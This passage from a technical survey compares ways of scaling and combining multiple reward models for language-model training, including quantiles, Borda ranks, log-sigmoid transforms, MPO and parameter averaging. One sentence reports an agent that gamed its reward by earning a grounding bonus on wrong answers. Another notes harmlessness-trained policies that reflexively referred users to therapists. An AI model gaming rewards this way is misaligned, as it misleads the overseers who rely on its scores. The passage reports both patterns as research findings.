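where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, z) / β) over the reference policy's answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With raw scores, Z(x) is almost impossible to estimate, because a few rare, very high-scoring answers dominate the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

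Most methods that fit a policy directly to the exact solution avoid Z(x) by comparing two answers to the same prompt, since it cancels out of the difference. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces the reward with its quantile instead. Because quantiles are uniform, the average becomes a simple integral:

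Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t / β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Z is the same for every prompt and every continuous reward model, so QRPO can train on single answers by moving log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) toward C(x, y)/β − log Z. With β = 0.1, this target is positive for answers whose quantile C(x, y) is above 0.77. At the start of training, QRPO therefore makes those answers more probable and all others less probable.

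With several reward models, this constant is no longer exact, because a weighted sum of quantiles is generally not uniform and its distribution depends on how the rewards are related. The developer could restore the constant by taking the quantile of the combined score against the reference policy. This keeps the order of the combined scores but changes the gaps between them.

### Experiments with one reward at a time

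Balashankar and colleagues trained versions of Google's PaLM-2 S model for helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, with a separate reward model for each. They estimated the quantiles from 100 reference answers per prompt and used a larger model as the judge. For helpfulness and harmlessness, quantiles gave higher win rates than raw scores and several rival methods at the same KL divergence. For summaries, quantiles did about as well as the best rival. They also performed about as well as GRPO, which uses z-scores within a group, so it isn't clear that quantiles are better than z-scores when there is only one reward.

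Balashankar and colleagues also reshaped the quantiles for particular uses. For a system that samples four answers and keeps the best, they trained on exp(10C), where C is the quantile, to emphasize the top of the scale. Win rates were up to 3% higher than the best rival's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. For harmlessness, they considered an attacker who tries repeatedly until the model gives a bad answer. Training on −exp(−10C), which emphasizes the bottom of the scale, raised the win rate of the worst of four answers by up to 5%. A developer combining several rewards could reshape only the harmlessness quantiles, but the researchers did not test this.

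As part of their case against raw scores, they plotted scores against ranks for 100 answers to each of ten prompts. On most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and the deviation differed between prompts. They therefore call the reward model miscalibrated. However, even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would produce a straight line only if quality were uniformly distributed among the answers.

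Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. Like DPO, SimPO learns from pairs, but it adjusts for length. REBEL fits the difference between two raw rewards. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers, for two base models and two training sets. The last column shows the share of test cases passed on LeetCode programming problems.

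| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

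QRPO was first or tied for first in every column. Its lead over REBEL, between 3.7 and 10.3 percentage points, is the closest comparison here of quantiles with raw scores, but REBEL also differs from QRPO by learning from pairs. The chat results are also weak evidence about precise quantiles, because the models used few reference answers per prompt. The UltraFeedback models used three. The Magpie-Air models used only one, so their estimated quantile was always 0 or 1, depending on whether the training answer scored at least as high as the reference answer.

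Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, come closer to using quantiles as a common scale. They sample some answers, then decide whether a better one would be worth the extra computation and waiting time. To subtract a penalty for these, they need a score with a stable unit. Quantiles let them use the same penalty settings for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and data set. But each combination used only one reward model, so the case for adding quantiles from several reward models rests mainly on the mathematics, not on these experiments.

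### Adding ranks as an election

Adding ranks is an old voting rule, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. When a developer adds ranks, the reward models are the voters and the answers are the candidates. In the first section's six-answer example, R wins with 8 Borda points, against 7 each for P and Q. (The rank sums in that table are higher by 2 because each answer's rank also counts the answer itself.)

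As the first section mentioned, Bradley-Terry training can itself amount to a Borda count, taken among the labelers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for labelers who differ in ways that the reward model cannot observe, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The reasoning is short. Suppose labelers compare all pairs equally often, and let p(y, y′) be the share who prefer y to y′. The training loss is lowest when, for every answer y,

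sum over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = sum over y′ of p(y, y′).

The right side is the answer's Borda count, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) expresses as pairwise victories divided by the number of voters. If we also count each answer as a tie with itself, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

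A developer who trains one reward model per group and then adds ranks thus in effect holds two elections, one within each group and one between the groups. The result of the second doesn't depend on the margins in the first. Suppose two groups of equal size compare two answers. The first group favors y by 51% to 49%, and the second favors y′ by 95% to 5%. Of all the labelers together, 72% prefer y′, but the rank sums are tied. The tie doesn't reflect how much clearer the second group's preference is, which matters if the first group is nearly indifferent. But if the first group's labelers were simply careless, the tie may be fairer than the pooled vote.

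The order that a reward model learns from its labels may not be meaningful. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of the labels for each pair favor y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and y₃ over y₁. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get the same score. If they compare y₁ and y₂ more often than the other pairs, y₁ gets the highest score, even though most labels comparing it with y₃ favor y₃. Quantiles preserve this order, although it results only from how often each pair was compared.

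Like min-max normalization, the Borda count depends on answers that no one would choose, though not on the same ones. Adding the terrible answer V, which reversed the min-max ranking of P and Q, raises the rank sum of each of the original six answers by 2, so their order stays the same. But suppose we add two answers that each score 9 on A and 1 on B. Both are worse than P on both rewards, but they lie between R and P on A. P's rank sum rises to 13 and R's only to 12, so P wins. The rank gap between two answers depends on how many others lie between them, so the gap between their quantiles depends on which answers the reference policy tends to generate.

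With ranks, a group also can't manipulate the result by exaggerating the size of a preference, so it has to misreport the order. If A's supporters rank P first and place the two worst answers, T and U, above Q, R and S, P wins with a rank sum of 9, and no other answer gets more than 8. To do this through pairwise labels, they would have to choose plainly bad answers over good ones, which a developer could detect more easily than exaggeration.

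### The lottery objection

The clearest difference between ranks and weighted sums is that R wins under ranks, which no weighting of the raw scores can achieve. Choosing R appears to be a mistake, because, as the discussion of frontier ranges showed, a lottery that picks P 75% of the time and Q otherwise matches R on A and scores higher on B (9.5 versus 8). A policy can be such a lottery, so a developer who wants high average scores has no reason to prefer R.

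However, the objection depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. On B, Q leads R by 12 points, while R leads P by only 2. The lottery benefits because the raw scores treat the first gap as six times as large as the second. If Q scored 13 on B instead of 20, the order of the answers would be the same, but the lottery would average 7.75 on B, and R, with 8, would be better. The lottery and R would tie on B if Q scored 14, which is 6 points above R.

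If B is a Bradley-Terry reward model, the objection therefore holds only if Q leads R by more than 6, which means that labels favor Q over R by more than 400 to 1. As noted above, labels can hardly distinguish a gap of 6 from one of 5 or 12, so the lottery's advantage may come from extrapolation. But if B is the number of test cases that a program passes, the difference between 8 and 20 is real, and choosing R by rank discards useful information.

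Using ranks also requires an assumption about gaps, because averaging a policy's ranks treats every step in rank as equally valuable. On B, R is two ranks above P and one below Q, so R's lead over P counts as twice Q's lead over R. The lottery's average rank is then 5.25 on A and 3.75 on B, while R's rank is 5 on both. A developer who trusts only the order can say that one answer is better than another, but has to assign some size to the gaps to say which of these two policies is better.

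The lottery objection also concerns averages, while each user sees only one answer. Under the lottery, each group would sometimes receive an answer it ranks fourth, so a developer who wants every answer to be acceptable to both groups may prefer R even if the gaps are accurate.

### Ties and sampling errors

Quantiles are uniform only when ties are negligible, so rewards with few possible values need careful handling. Suppose a program either passes a check or fails it. On a hard problem where 99% of the reference answers fail, the "at most" definition gives a passing program 1 and a failing one 0.99. On an easy problem where 1% fail, it gives them 1 and 0.01. The gap between passing and failing is therefore only 0.01 when success is rare, but 0.99 when failure is rare.

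If ties count as half a win, the gap between passing and failing is 0.5 in both cases. This treats mirror-image cases alike and avoids the very large penalties that z-scores give to rare failures, but the rewards no longer have equal variances. A check that fails 1% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.29 for a continuous reward, so the developer may have to give an important safety check a larger weight.

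Ties also invalidate QRPO's formula for Z. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre derive a separate constant for rewards with few possible values, but treat the share of test cases passed as continuous. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) also keep the "at most" definition for such rewards and acknowledge that this makes their solution only approximate.

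Developers estimate quantiles from a limited number of reference answers. With M answers, the estimate of a true quantile q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/M). In the middle of the scale, this is 0.09 for 30 answers and 0.05 for 100. Near the top, the error is smaller in absolute terms, but it hides differences between the best answers. If an answer's true quantile is 0.99, all 30 reference answers score below it with probability 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues find that the estimate is then exactly 1, the same as for the best possible answer. With 100 reference answers, this happens 37% of the time.

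Training makes such answers common. Under the exact solution for one quantile reward, 63% of the policy's answers lie above the reference policy's 90th percentile when β = 0.1, and above its 99th when β = 0.01. With several rewards, two answers that both receive a 1 for helpfulness are ranked by the other rewards alone, even if one is clearly more helpful.

Stretching the top of the scale makes the errors larger. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues analyze a quantile transformation for a model that gets four attempts at each problem. With 30 reference answers, the standard deviation of the transformed reward is 2.6% of its range at the median and 18.3% at the 90th percentile. These errors don't average out because training reuses the same reference answers throughout.

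Including an answer in its own reference sample also biases its quantile upward. The best of 10 answers always gets a quantile of 1, although its true quantile averages 10/11. Jacobson and colleagues find a similar bias when they fit a curve to the first batch of scores, and they correct it with a model trained on other prompts.

Using more reference answers reduces these errors and takes little time compared with training. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues generated 30 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems in about half an hour, while one training run took 10 to 12 hours. But answers that are better than everything in a fixed sample can't be ranked against each other. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre suggest updating the reference policy as the model improves. This makes it possible to distinguish between the best answers again, but with several rewards it also changes how much a given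 improvement in each reward counts.

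## Scales taken from the preference model or the reference policy

Min-max normalization, z-scores and quantiles all make some statistic equal across reward models. Another approach derives the transformation from what a score means. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores gives the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other. Probabilities are already on a common scale, so a developer could combine them without equalizing the scores' means and variances.

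### The probability that an answer is good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with the goal of training. They want the policy to produce the answers that the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones. Each answer's original probability should therefore be multiplied by its chance of being good:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

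With β = 1, this is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's good answers. A smaller β shifts more probability toward the answers most likely to be good. The exact solution from the first section has the same form, except that its factor is exp(u/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two factors are equal if

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. If the reference answer's score is r_ref(x), the Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), so

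u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

They call this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores for each prompt.

With several reward models, the goal becomes an answer that is good on every property. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

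log P(good on every property) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

So adding the transformed scores amounts to a logical "and". The independence has to hold for a given prompt and answer. Learning that a labeler judged this answer helpful must not change the chance that a labeler judges it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across answers.

### Smaller gains for better answers

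The transformation rewards improvement mainly where an answer is worse than the reference.

| Score minus reference score | Chance of being good | Transformed score | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.97 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.01 |

An extra point of raw score adds almost a full point to the transformed score when an answer is far below the reference, but almost nothing when it is far above, because the chance of being good can't exceed 100%. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the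 larger shift would mostly reflect noise.

The same property changes how rewards trade off. In their example, one answer is balanced and the other is extreme:

| | Balanced answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | 90% | 45% |
| Chance of beating the reference on harmlessness | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
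| Chance of being good on both | 81% | 45% |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal because a very high harmlessness score makes up for mediocre helpfulness. If both answers start out equally probable, the transformation makes the balanced one 1.8 times as probable as the extreme one with β = 1, and about 400 times as probable with β = 0.1.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on assuming the two judgments are independent. The balanced answer's chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90% however the judgments are related, and the extreme answer's is between 44% and 45%. The assumption matters more when objectives overlap. If politeness and friendliness are really one judgment with a 70% chance of success, multiplying their probabilities counts it twice and gives 49% instead of 70%.

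The transformation picks R in the six-answer example from the first section, as adding ranks did. If the reference scores are the medians of the six answers (4.5 on A and 6.5 on B), the chance of being good on both is 79% for R, 58% for S, 38% for P and 8% for Q. The lottery between P and Q from the previous section has no advantage here, because P and Q are each probably worse than the reference on one of the two rewards.

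### The reference score replaces the weight

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they are log-probabilities. The developer controls the balance between objectives by choosing the reference scores. With a lower reference score for helpfulness, answers count as helpful at a lower reward score, so training shifts toward improving harmlessness earlier.

The right reference depends on the property. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", which is safe enough for nearly any prompt. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that property they used the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. To predict this percentile for new prompts, they sampled 64 answers per training prompt and trained two small models to estimate the scores' mean and standard deviation. When combining both rewards, they lowered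 the references to the median or 75th percentile because answers that do well on both are harder to find.

The transformation does not remove differences in scale. It is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1 below the reference, so poor answers are ranked by almost the raw sum of their scores. If the harmlessness labelers are twice as consistent as the helpfulness labelers, an equally bad failure might score 6 points below the reference on harmlessness and 3 points below it on helpfulness, and the transformed scores would be −6.0 and −3.0. This is correct if "good" means that a labeler of the kind the developer hired would prefer the answer to the reference. But if "good" is supposed to describe the answer itself, the result is wrongly affected by how consistent the labelers were.

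### Experiments in 2024 and later variants

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. An answer counted as a success if it beat the reference policy's median on both properties. The transformed rewards gave a higher success rate at every distance from the reference policy. These rewards also did better when used to pick the best of up to 191 answers sampled from the unchanged policy.

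Part of this advantage comes from the measure, which counts answers that are good on both properties, the kind the transformation is designed to produce. Other results don't depend on this measure. When only one reward was used, policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a therapist or another professional. The transformation reduced both patterns. Both of its parts were needed, since centering the scores alone made no difference and applying the log-sigmoid without centering made the results worse.

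Later work has mostly kept the shape of the curve and dropped the derivation. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economic models in which each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last. Below a threshold τ, the version they selected doubles the shortfall, and above it, gains are logarithmic:

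2(r − τ) if r is at most τ, and log(r − τ + 1) if r is higher.

They applied it only to harmlessness and added the raw helpfulness score. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. However, they did not report a comparison with a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness, so some of the gain may have come from the doubled penalty alone. They also fixed the threshold at zero, which has no particular meaning for a Bradley-Terry score.

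Others multiply rewards directly. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for training vision-language models, uses a product as a logical gate, so an answer that scores zero on one reward gets nothing for the others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, the reward was a weighted sum of correctness and a bonus for grounding, minus several penalties. The agent learned to exploit the fact that it could earn the grounding bonus even when its answer was wrong, a problem that such gates prevent.

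Flattening the top of the scale can also slow training. *SHIFT* (2026) trained a video generator using reward models with unbounded scores. When it passed these scores through σ, they bunched up near 0 or 1, the differences within each group almost vanished, and training stalled, so it kept the raw scores and clipped the advantages. The log-sigmoid flattens only high scores, so it would still distinguish between bad answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, which *SHIFT* did not do, would also restore the size of the advantages.

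### MPO's operator

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO* (Mixing Preference Optimization), take each reward's zero point from the reference policy. They normalize a reward by

normalized r(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log E_ref[exp(r(x, z) / β)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers z. The subtracted term is β · log Z(x), with the same Z(x) as in the exact solution. The result therefore equals β · log(π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π_r is the policy that would be optimal for this reward alone. An answer gets a normalized score of zero if training on this reward alone would leave its probability unchanged.

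Wang, Gui and colleagues state that the operator puts all rewards on a "shared scale". Their proof shows only that the ranges of any two normalized rewards overlap. If every score from one reward were lower than every score from the other, the probabilities of the first reward's optimal policy would add up to less than 1, which is impossible. But overlapping ranges can still have very different widths. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, and β = 1:

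| Reward | Raw scores | Normalized scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 0 | 0.38 and −0.62 | 1 |
| Second | 0 and 10 | −9.31 and 0.69 | 10 |

The operator has shifted both rewards without changing either gap. Wang, Gui and colleagues themselves prove that such a shift does not change the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards.

The shift does matter for their main application, max-min training, which maximizes the result for whichever reward does worst and so, like any minimum, needs a common zero. With the operator, each reward's objective (its average normalized score minus the KL penalty) works out to

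−β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Every reward now has its maximum, zero, at its own optimal policy, so max-min training minimizes the largest divergence from any of these optimal policies. This is a sensible common zero, but the units still differ. The resulting policy therefore still mostly follows the reward with the wider scale, even though the max-min rule is meant to protect whoever is worst off. In the two-answer example, the max-min policy gives the answer that the first reward scores higher a probability of only 12%. If both gaps were 1, it would be 50%.

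In a test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, MPO's lowest win rate against the reference model was 53.1% with β = 0.5, compared with 46.1% for max-min training on z-scored rewards. With β = 0.1, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%. These results don't isolate the operator, because MPO combined policies trained directly on preference pairs, while the other method used separate public reward models. (The section "Combining policies instead of scores" takes up this kind of combination.)

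*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) explains why max-min rules need a common zero. It considers rules that combine people's rewards for one answer without using the rewards for other answers. Under weak conditions, a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only such rule whose ranking of answers stays the same when arbitrary constants are added to people's rewards. MPO's operator avoids this restriction by using the scores of other answers. The theorem takes the units of reward from the choice model, so it does not show that they are comparable between people.

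### What a wide gap says about people

When reward models represent groups of people, the units of reward determine whose preferences count for more. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer y to y′, with a Bradley-Terry gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer y′ with a gap of 10. Weighting the raw gaps by group size gives 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 10 = −2.3, so y′ wins. If the developer first equalizes the ranges or variances of the groups' rewards on these two answers, y wins by 70 to 30.

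Harsanyi's theorem, described in the section on equal ranges, is the main argument for a sum that includes intensity of preference. Its utilities reflect the risks people would accept. For example, if y would be a disaster for the minority, they would refuse even a small chance of it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a version of the theorem that treats everyone symmetrically and concludes that a reward model should represent people's average utility.

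Symmetry doesn't determine the units, though, because doubling one person's utilities changes the average but not that person's preferences. Aouad and colleagues fix the units by assuming that each person compares the options' utilities after adding random noise with the same spread for everyone. If this is true, people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. But if some people are just more careful, part of the difference in their utility gaps reflects care rather than strength of preference, and Xing showed that we cannot separate the two using labels alone. Aouad and colleagues also note that their utilities describe definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's describe lotteries.

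### Recovering an average from pooled labels

Even if consistency measures strength, a single reward model trained on everyone's labels does not learn the average utility. In the example, 73% of the majority's labels favor y, while almost none of the minority's do. Overall, 51% of the labels favor y, so the reward model ranks it slightly higher, although its average utility is 2.3 points lower. A stronger minority objection would hardly change the ranking, because nearly all of the minority's labels already oppose y.

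Aouad and colleagues describe the bias for the case where utilities are linear in an answer's features and the feature differences between compared answers are normally distributed. The reward model then learns a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is p(1 − p) for a pair where they pick one answer with probability p. This variance is 0.20 for someone who chooses the same way 73% of the time and 0.05 for someone who does so 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, a person's influence levels off as the utility gaps between answers widen. People with completely consistent choices therefore still have influence, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that they are ignored. Compared with a person whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1, a person with a standard deviation of 3 has about 1.7 times the influence, and even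 someone with arbitrarily wide gaps has at most about twice the influence.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, ignores the size of the gaps and chooses scores whose order agrees with as many labels as possible. They prove that this recovers the order of the average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that every deviation is as likely as its mirror image. When two answers have the same average utility, this symmetry gives each answer half the labels. Raising one answer's average raises its share, so the majority always favors the answer with the higher average.

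One test used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how 200 simulated people, based on interviews with real individuals, would choose between pairs of answers. The reward model's direction was 63 degrees from the true average with the usual training method and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The true average came from the simulated choice probabilities, so it too assumes that consistent choices show strong preferences.

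The sign estimator has two limits. First, it recovers only an order or, for linear utilities, a direction, so it doesn't determine how wide the reward's scale should be when a developer combines it with another reward. Second, the symmetry assumption excludes a strongly opposed minority. With the 70% and 30% groups above, the sign estimator also ranks y first, because most labels favor it. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this form to criticize the usual method, but their method would make the same choice.

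Shirali and colleagues show that, in general, no method can recover the average reward without information about who gave which label. A developer who can identify the groups can train a reward model for each one and average the models' rewards, but then has to decide again whether the rewards are in comparable units.

### Other signs of a strong preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, in addition to the choices themselves, as evidence of preference strength. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. If one labeler takes 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 seconds on another, ResponseRank trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger difference in reward. It compares times only within similar sets of labels, such as those from one person, because some people are faster than others. It also uses only the order of the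 times, so one very slow decision can't distort the result.

They want such evidence for a practical reason, which is that most training sets have only one label for each pair. If the score gaps were fitted to those labels alone, they could grow without limit, because a wider gap always makes the observed choice more probable. In practice, the gaps stay finite because the network gives similar answers similar scores, so their size depends on how the network generalizes as well as on the labelers.

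In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. To test it with real labels, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set with labels from 227 people, and scored the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using response times did not raise the score, perhaps because the labelers also had to answer other questions about each pair. Asking labelers whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the agreement among four labelers raised it by 3.0 points.

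Agreement between annotators worked best as a signal, but it is the least informative about how strongly people feel. Four people can agree that one answer is better without caring much about the difference. Response times and stated preference strength come closer to measuring that strength, but ResponseRank compares them only within one person's labels, so it can't show whether one person cares more than another.

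Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that comparing a poem's score with a program's score "is not grounded" if labelers compare poems only with poems and code only with code. This limit applies to both ResponseRank and Bradley-Terry training. It also applies to separate reward models for clarity and harmlessness, since no label shows how much clarity a person would give up for a safer answer. Labels that compare whole answers could supply this information for objectives, as they did when Shen and colleagues learned one user's weights. Labels cannot supply the corresponding information for two groups of people, because nobody can directly compare their own experience of an answer with someone else's.

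### Equal scales when strength is unknown

Defenders of equal scales can accept that people differ in how much they care, but argue that a developer who can't measure the difference shouldn't use labeling habits as a proxy for it. MacAskill and colleagues made a similar argument about the stakes of moral theories. On this view, equal ranges or variances are a fair way to divide influence. Using the raw Bradley-Terry units is also a choice, and it favors whoever labels most consistently.

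People may also exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule ignores magnitudes and counts only which answer each person prefers in each pair. This goes further than equalizing ranges or variances, which still uses the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's scores.

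Ignoring magnitudes can lower total utility, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show for random dictatorship, a rule that in effect lets a randomly drawn person decide. When a small group strongly opposes something that a large majority weakly prefers, the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility. The proof assumes that strengths of preference are real and comparable, which defenders of equal scales doubt.

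The choice of scale matters more when people disagree about which option is better than when they differ only in how strongly they seem to prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices in four data sets. In decisions about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences. If everyone's preferences point in the same direction, rescaling them cannot change which option wins, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the magnitudes reflect strong feeling or consistent choices. In choices between language-model answers and in dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare, people also differed in direction, so the scale can change the outcome. Even so, in all four data sets random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total.

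## Combining policies instead of scores

A developer who doesn't want to choose a scale can try to avoid adding scores. One way is to train a separate policy on each reward and then combine the policies. Another is to choose a policy by a rule whose result doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant. Both depend less on arbitrary units, but each relies on a scale of its own.

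### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combined policies by averaging their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model responds. They copied a pretrained model, trained each copy on one reward, and averaged the resulting specialists. With two specialists, whose parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, the combined model has the parameters

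θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂.

Setting λ to 0 gives the first specialist, setting it to 1 gives the second, and values in between give compromises. With more rewards, each specialist gets its own coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1. Averaging takes no further training, so users can choose λ after the specialists are trained, for example by trying several values on test prompts. A weighted sum of rewards requires another training run for every new set of weights.

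This kind of averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues rely on the observation that copies of one pretrained model stay close enough together for it to work. Their working hypothesis is that, for each reward r,

r(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ) · r(θ₁) + λ · r(θ₂),

where r(θ) is the average reward of the model with parameters θ. The right side is what a developer would get by picking a specialist at random for every prompt, so the hypothesis is that averaging the parameters does at least as well as this lottery.

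One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize news, with one reward for completeness and one for faithfulness to the article. For a story about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness specialist mentioned killings of suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The faithfulness specialist wrote only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the summaries gradually lost details.

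Rame and colleagues compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for weighted sums. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for weighted sums, and on image captions it was 0.140 for both. Averaging came close to weighted sums with only two training runs.

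Averaging did worse when rewards were opposed. In image generation, averaging beat weighted-sum training on two similar measures of beauty, but weighted-sum training scored higher after the researchers added a detector of unsafe images. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so it conflicted with the other two rewards. Opposed rewards probably make the specialists differ more, which makes averaging less reliable. Rame and colleagues suggest training on the weighted sum first, then training the specialists from the resulting model. In captioning, adding a model trained on the weighted sum to the average also improved the Pareto front.

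More recent tests found similar limits. *LEMUR* (2026) trained policies for a simulated running robot on the preferences of two teachers, who weighted the same two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. None of the averaged policies was an adequate compromise, even though the teachers disagreed only mildly and the policies had the same starting parameters. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared averaged language models with models trained directly for particular weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaging came closer to the directly trained models overall than picking the nearest already trained model did, but with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the averaged model's reward was far below the directly trained model's. The comparison used only one training run per model.

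*Self-OPD* (2026), a method for image generators, combines scores instead of policies. It samples several candidates, z-scores each reward, and ranks the candidates by the weighted sum. The paper argues that this avoids conflicts between the objectives' gradients and that the top-ranked candidate already does well on all rewards. But a candidate can have the highest weighted sum without doing well on every reward. In the six-answer example, Q has the highest sum of z-scores but ranks only fourth on reward A.

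### Specialists trained on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, trained each specialist on a mixture of rewards. With two rewards, one model might learn from 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other from 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂. They then choose the coefficients so that the mixtures add up to the user's weights μ₁ and μ₂:

0.6λ₁ + 0.4λ₂ = μ₁ and 0.4λ₁ + 0.6λ₂ = μ₂.

A user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first model unchanged. For a user who cares only about r₁, the coefficients are 3 and −2, so the method extrapolates beyond both trained models.

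The table shows the area that each method's front covers, where higher is better.

| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or harmless answers | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful or humorous answers | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful or preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual or relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete or relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual or complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 |

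Part of the gain came from how Xie and colleagues chose the coefficients. When they used the user's weights directly as the coefficients, with the same models, the results were worse than those of rewarded soups on the last trade-off and only slightly better on the two above it. They also moved the combined model further from the starting model, which improved the front for helpful and harmless answers.

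Mixing the rewards during training brings back the problem of scale. If r₁'s scale is ten times as wide as r₂'s, the mixtures above give r₁ effective weights of 94% and 87%. Both models then learn almost the same behavior, so averaging them offers the user little choice.
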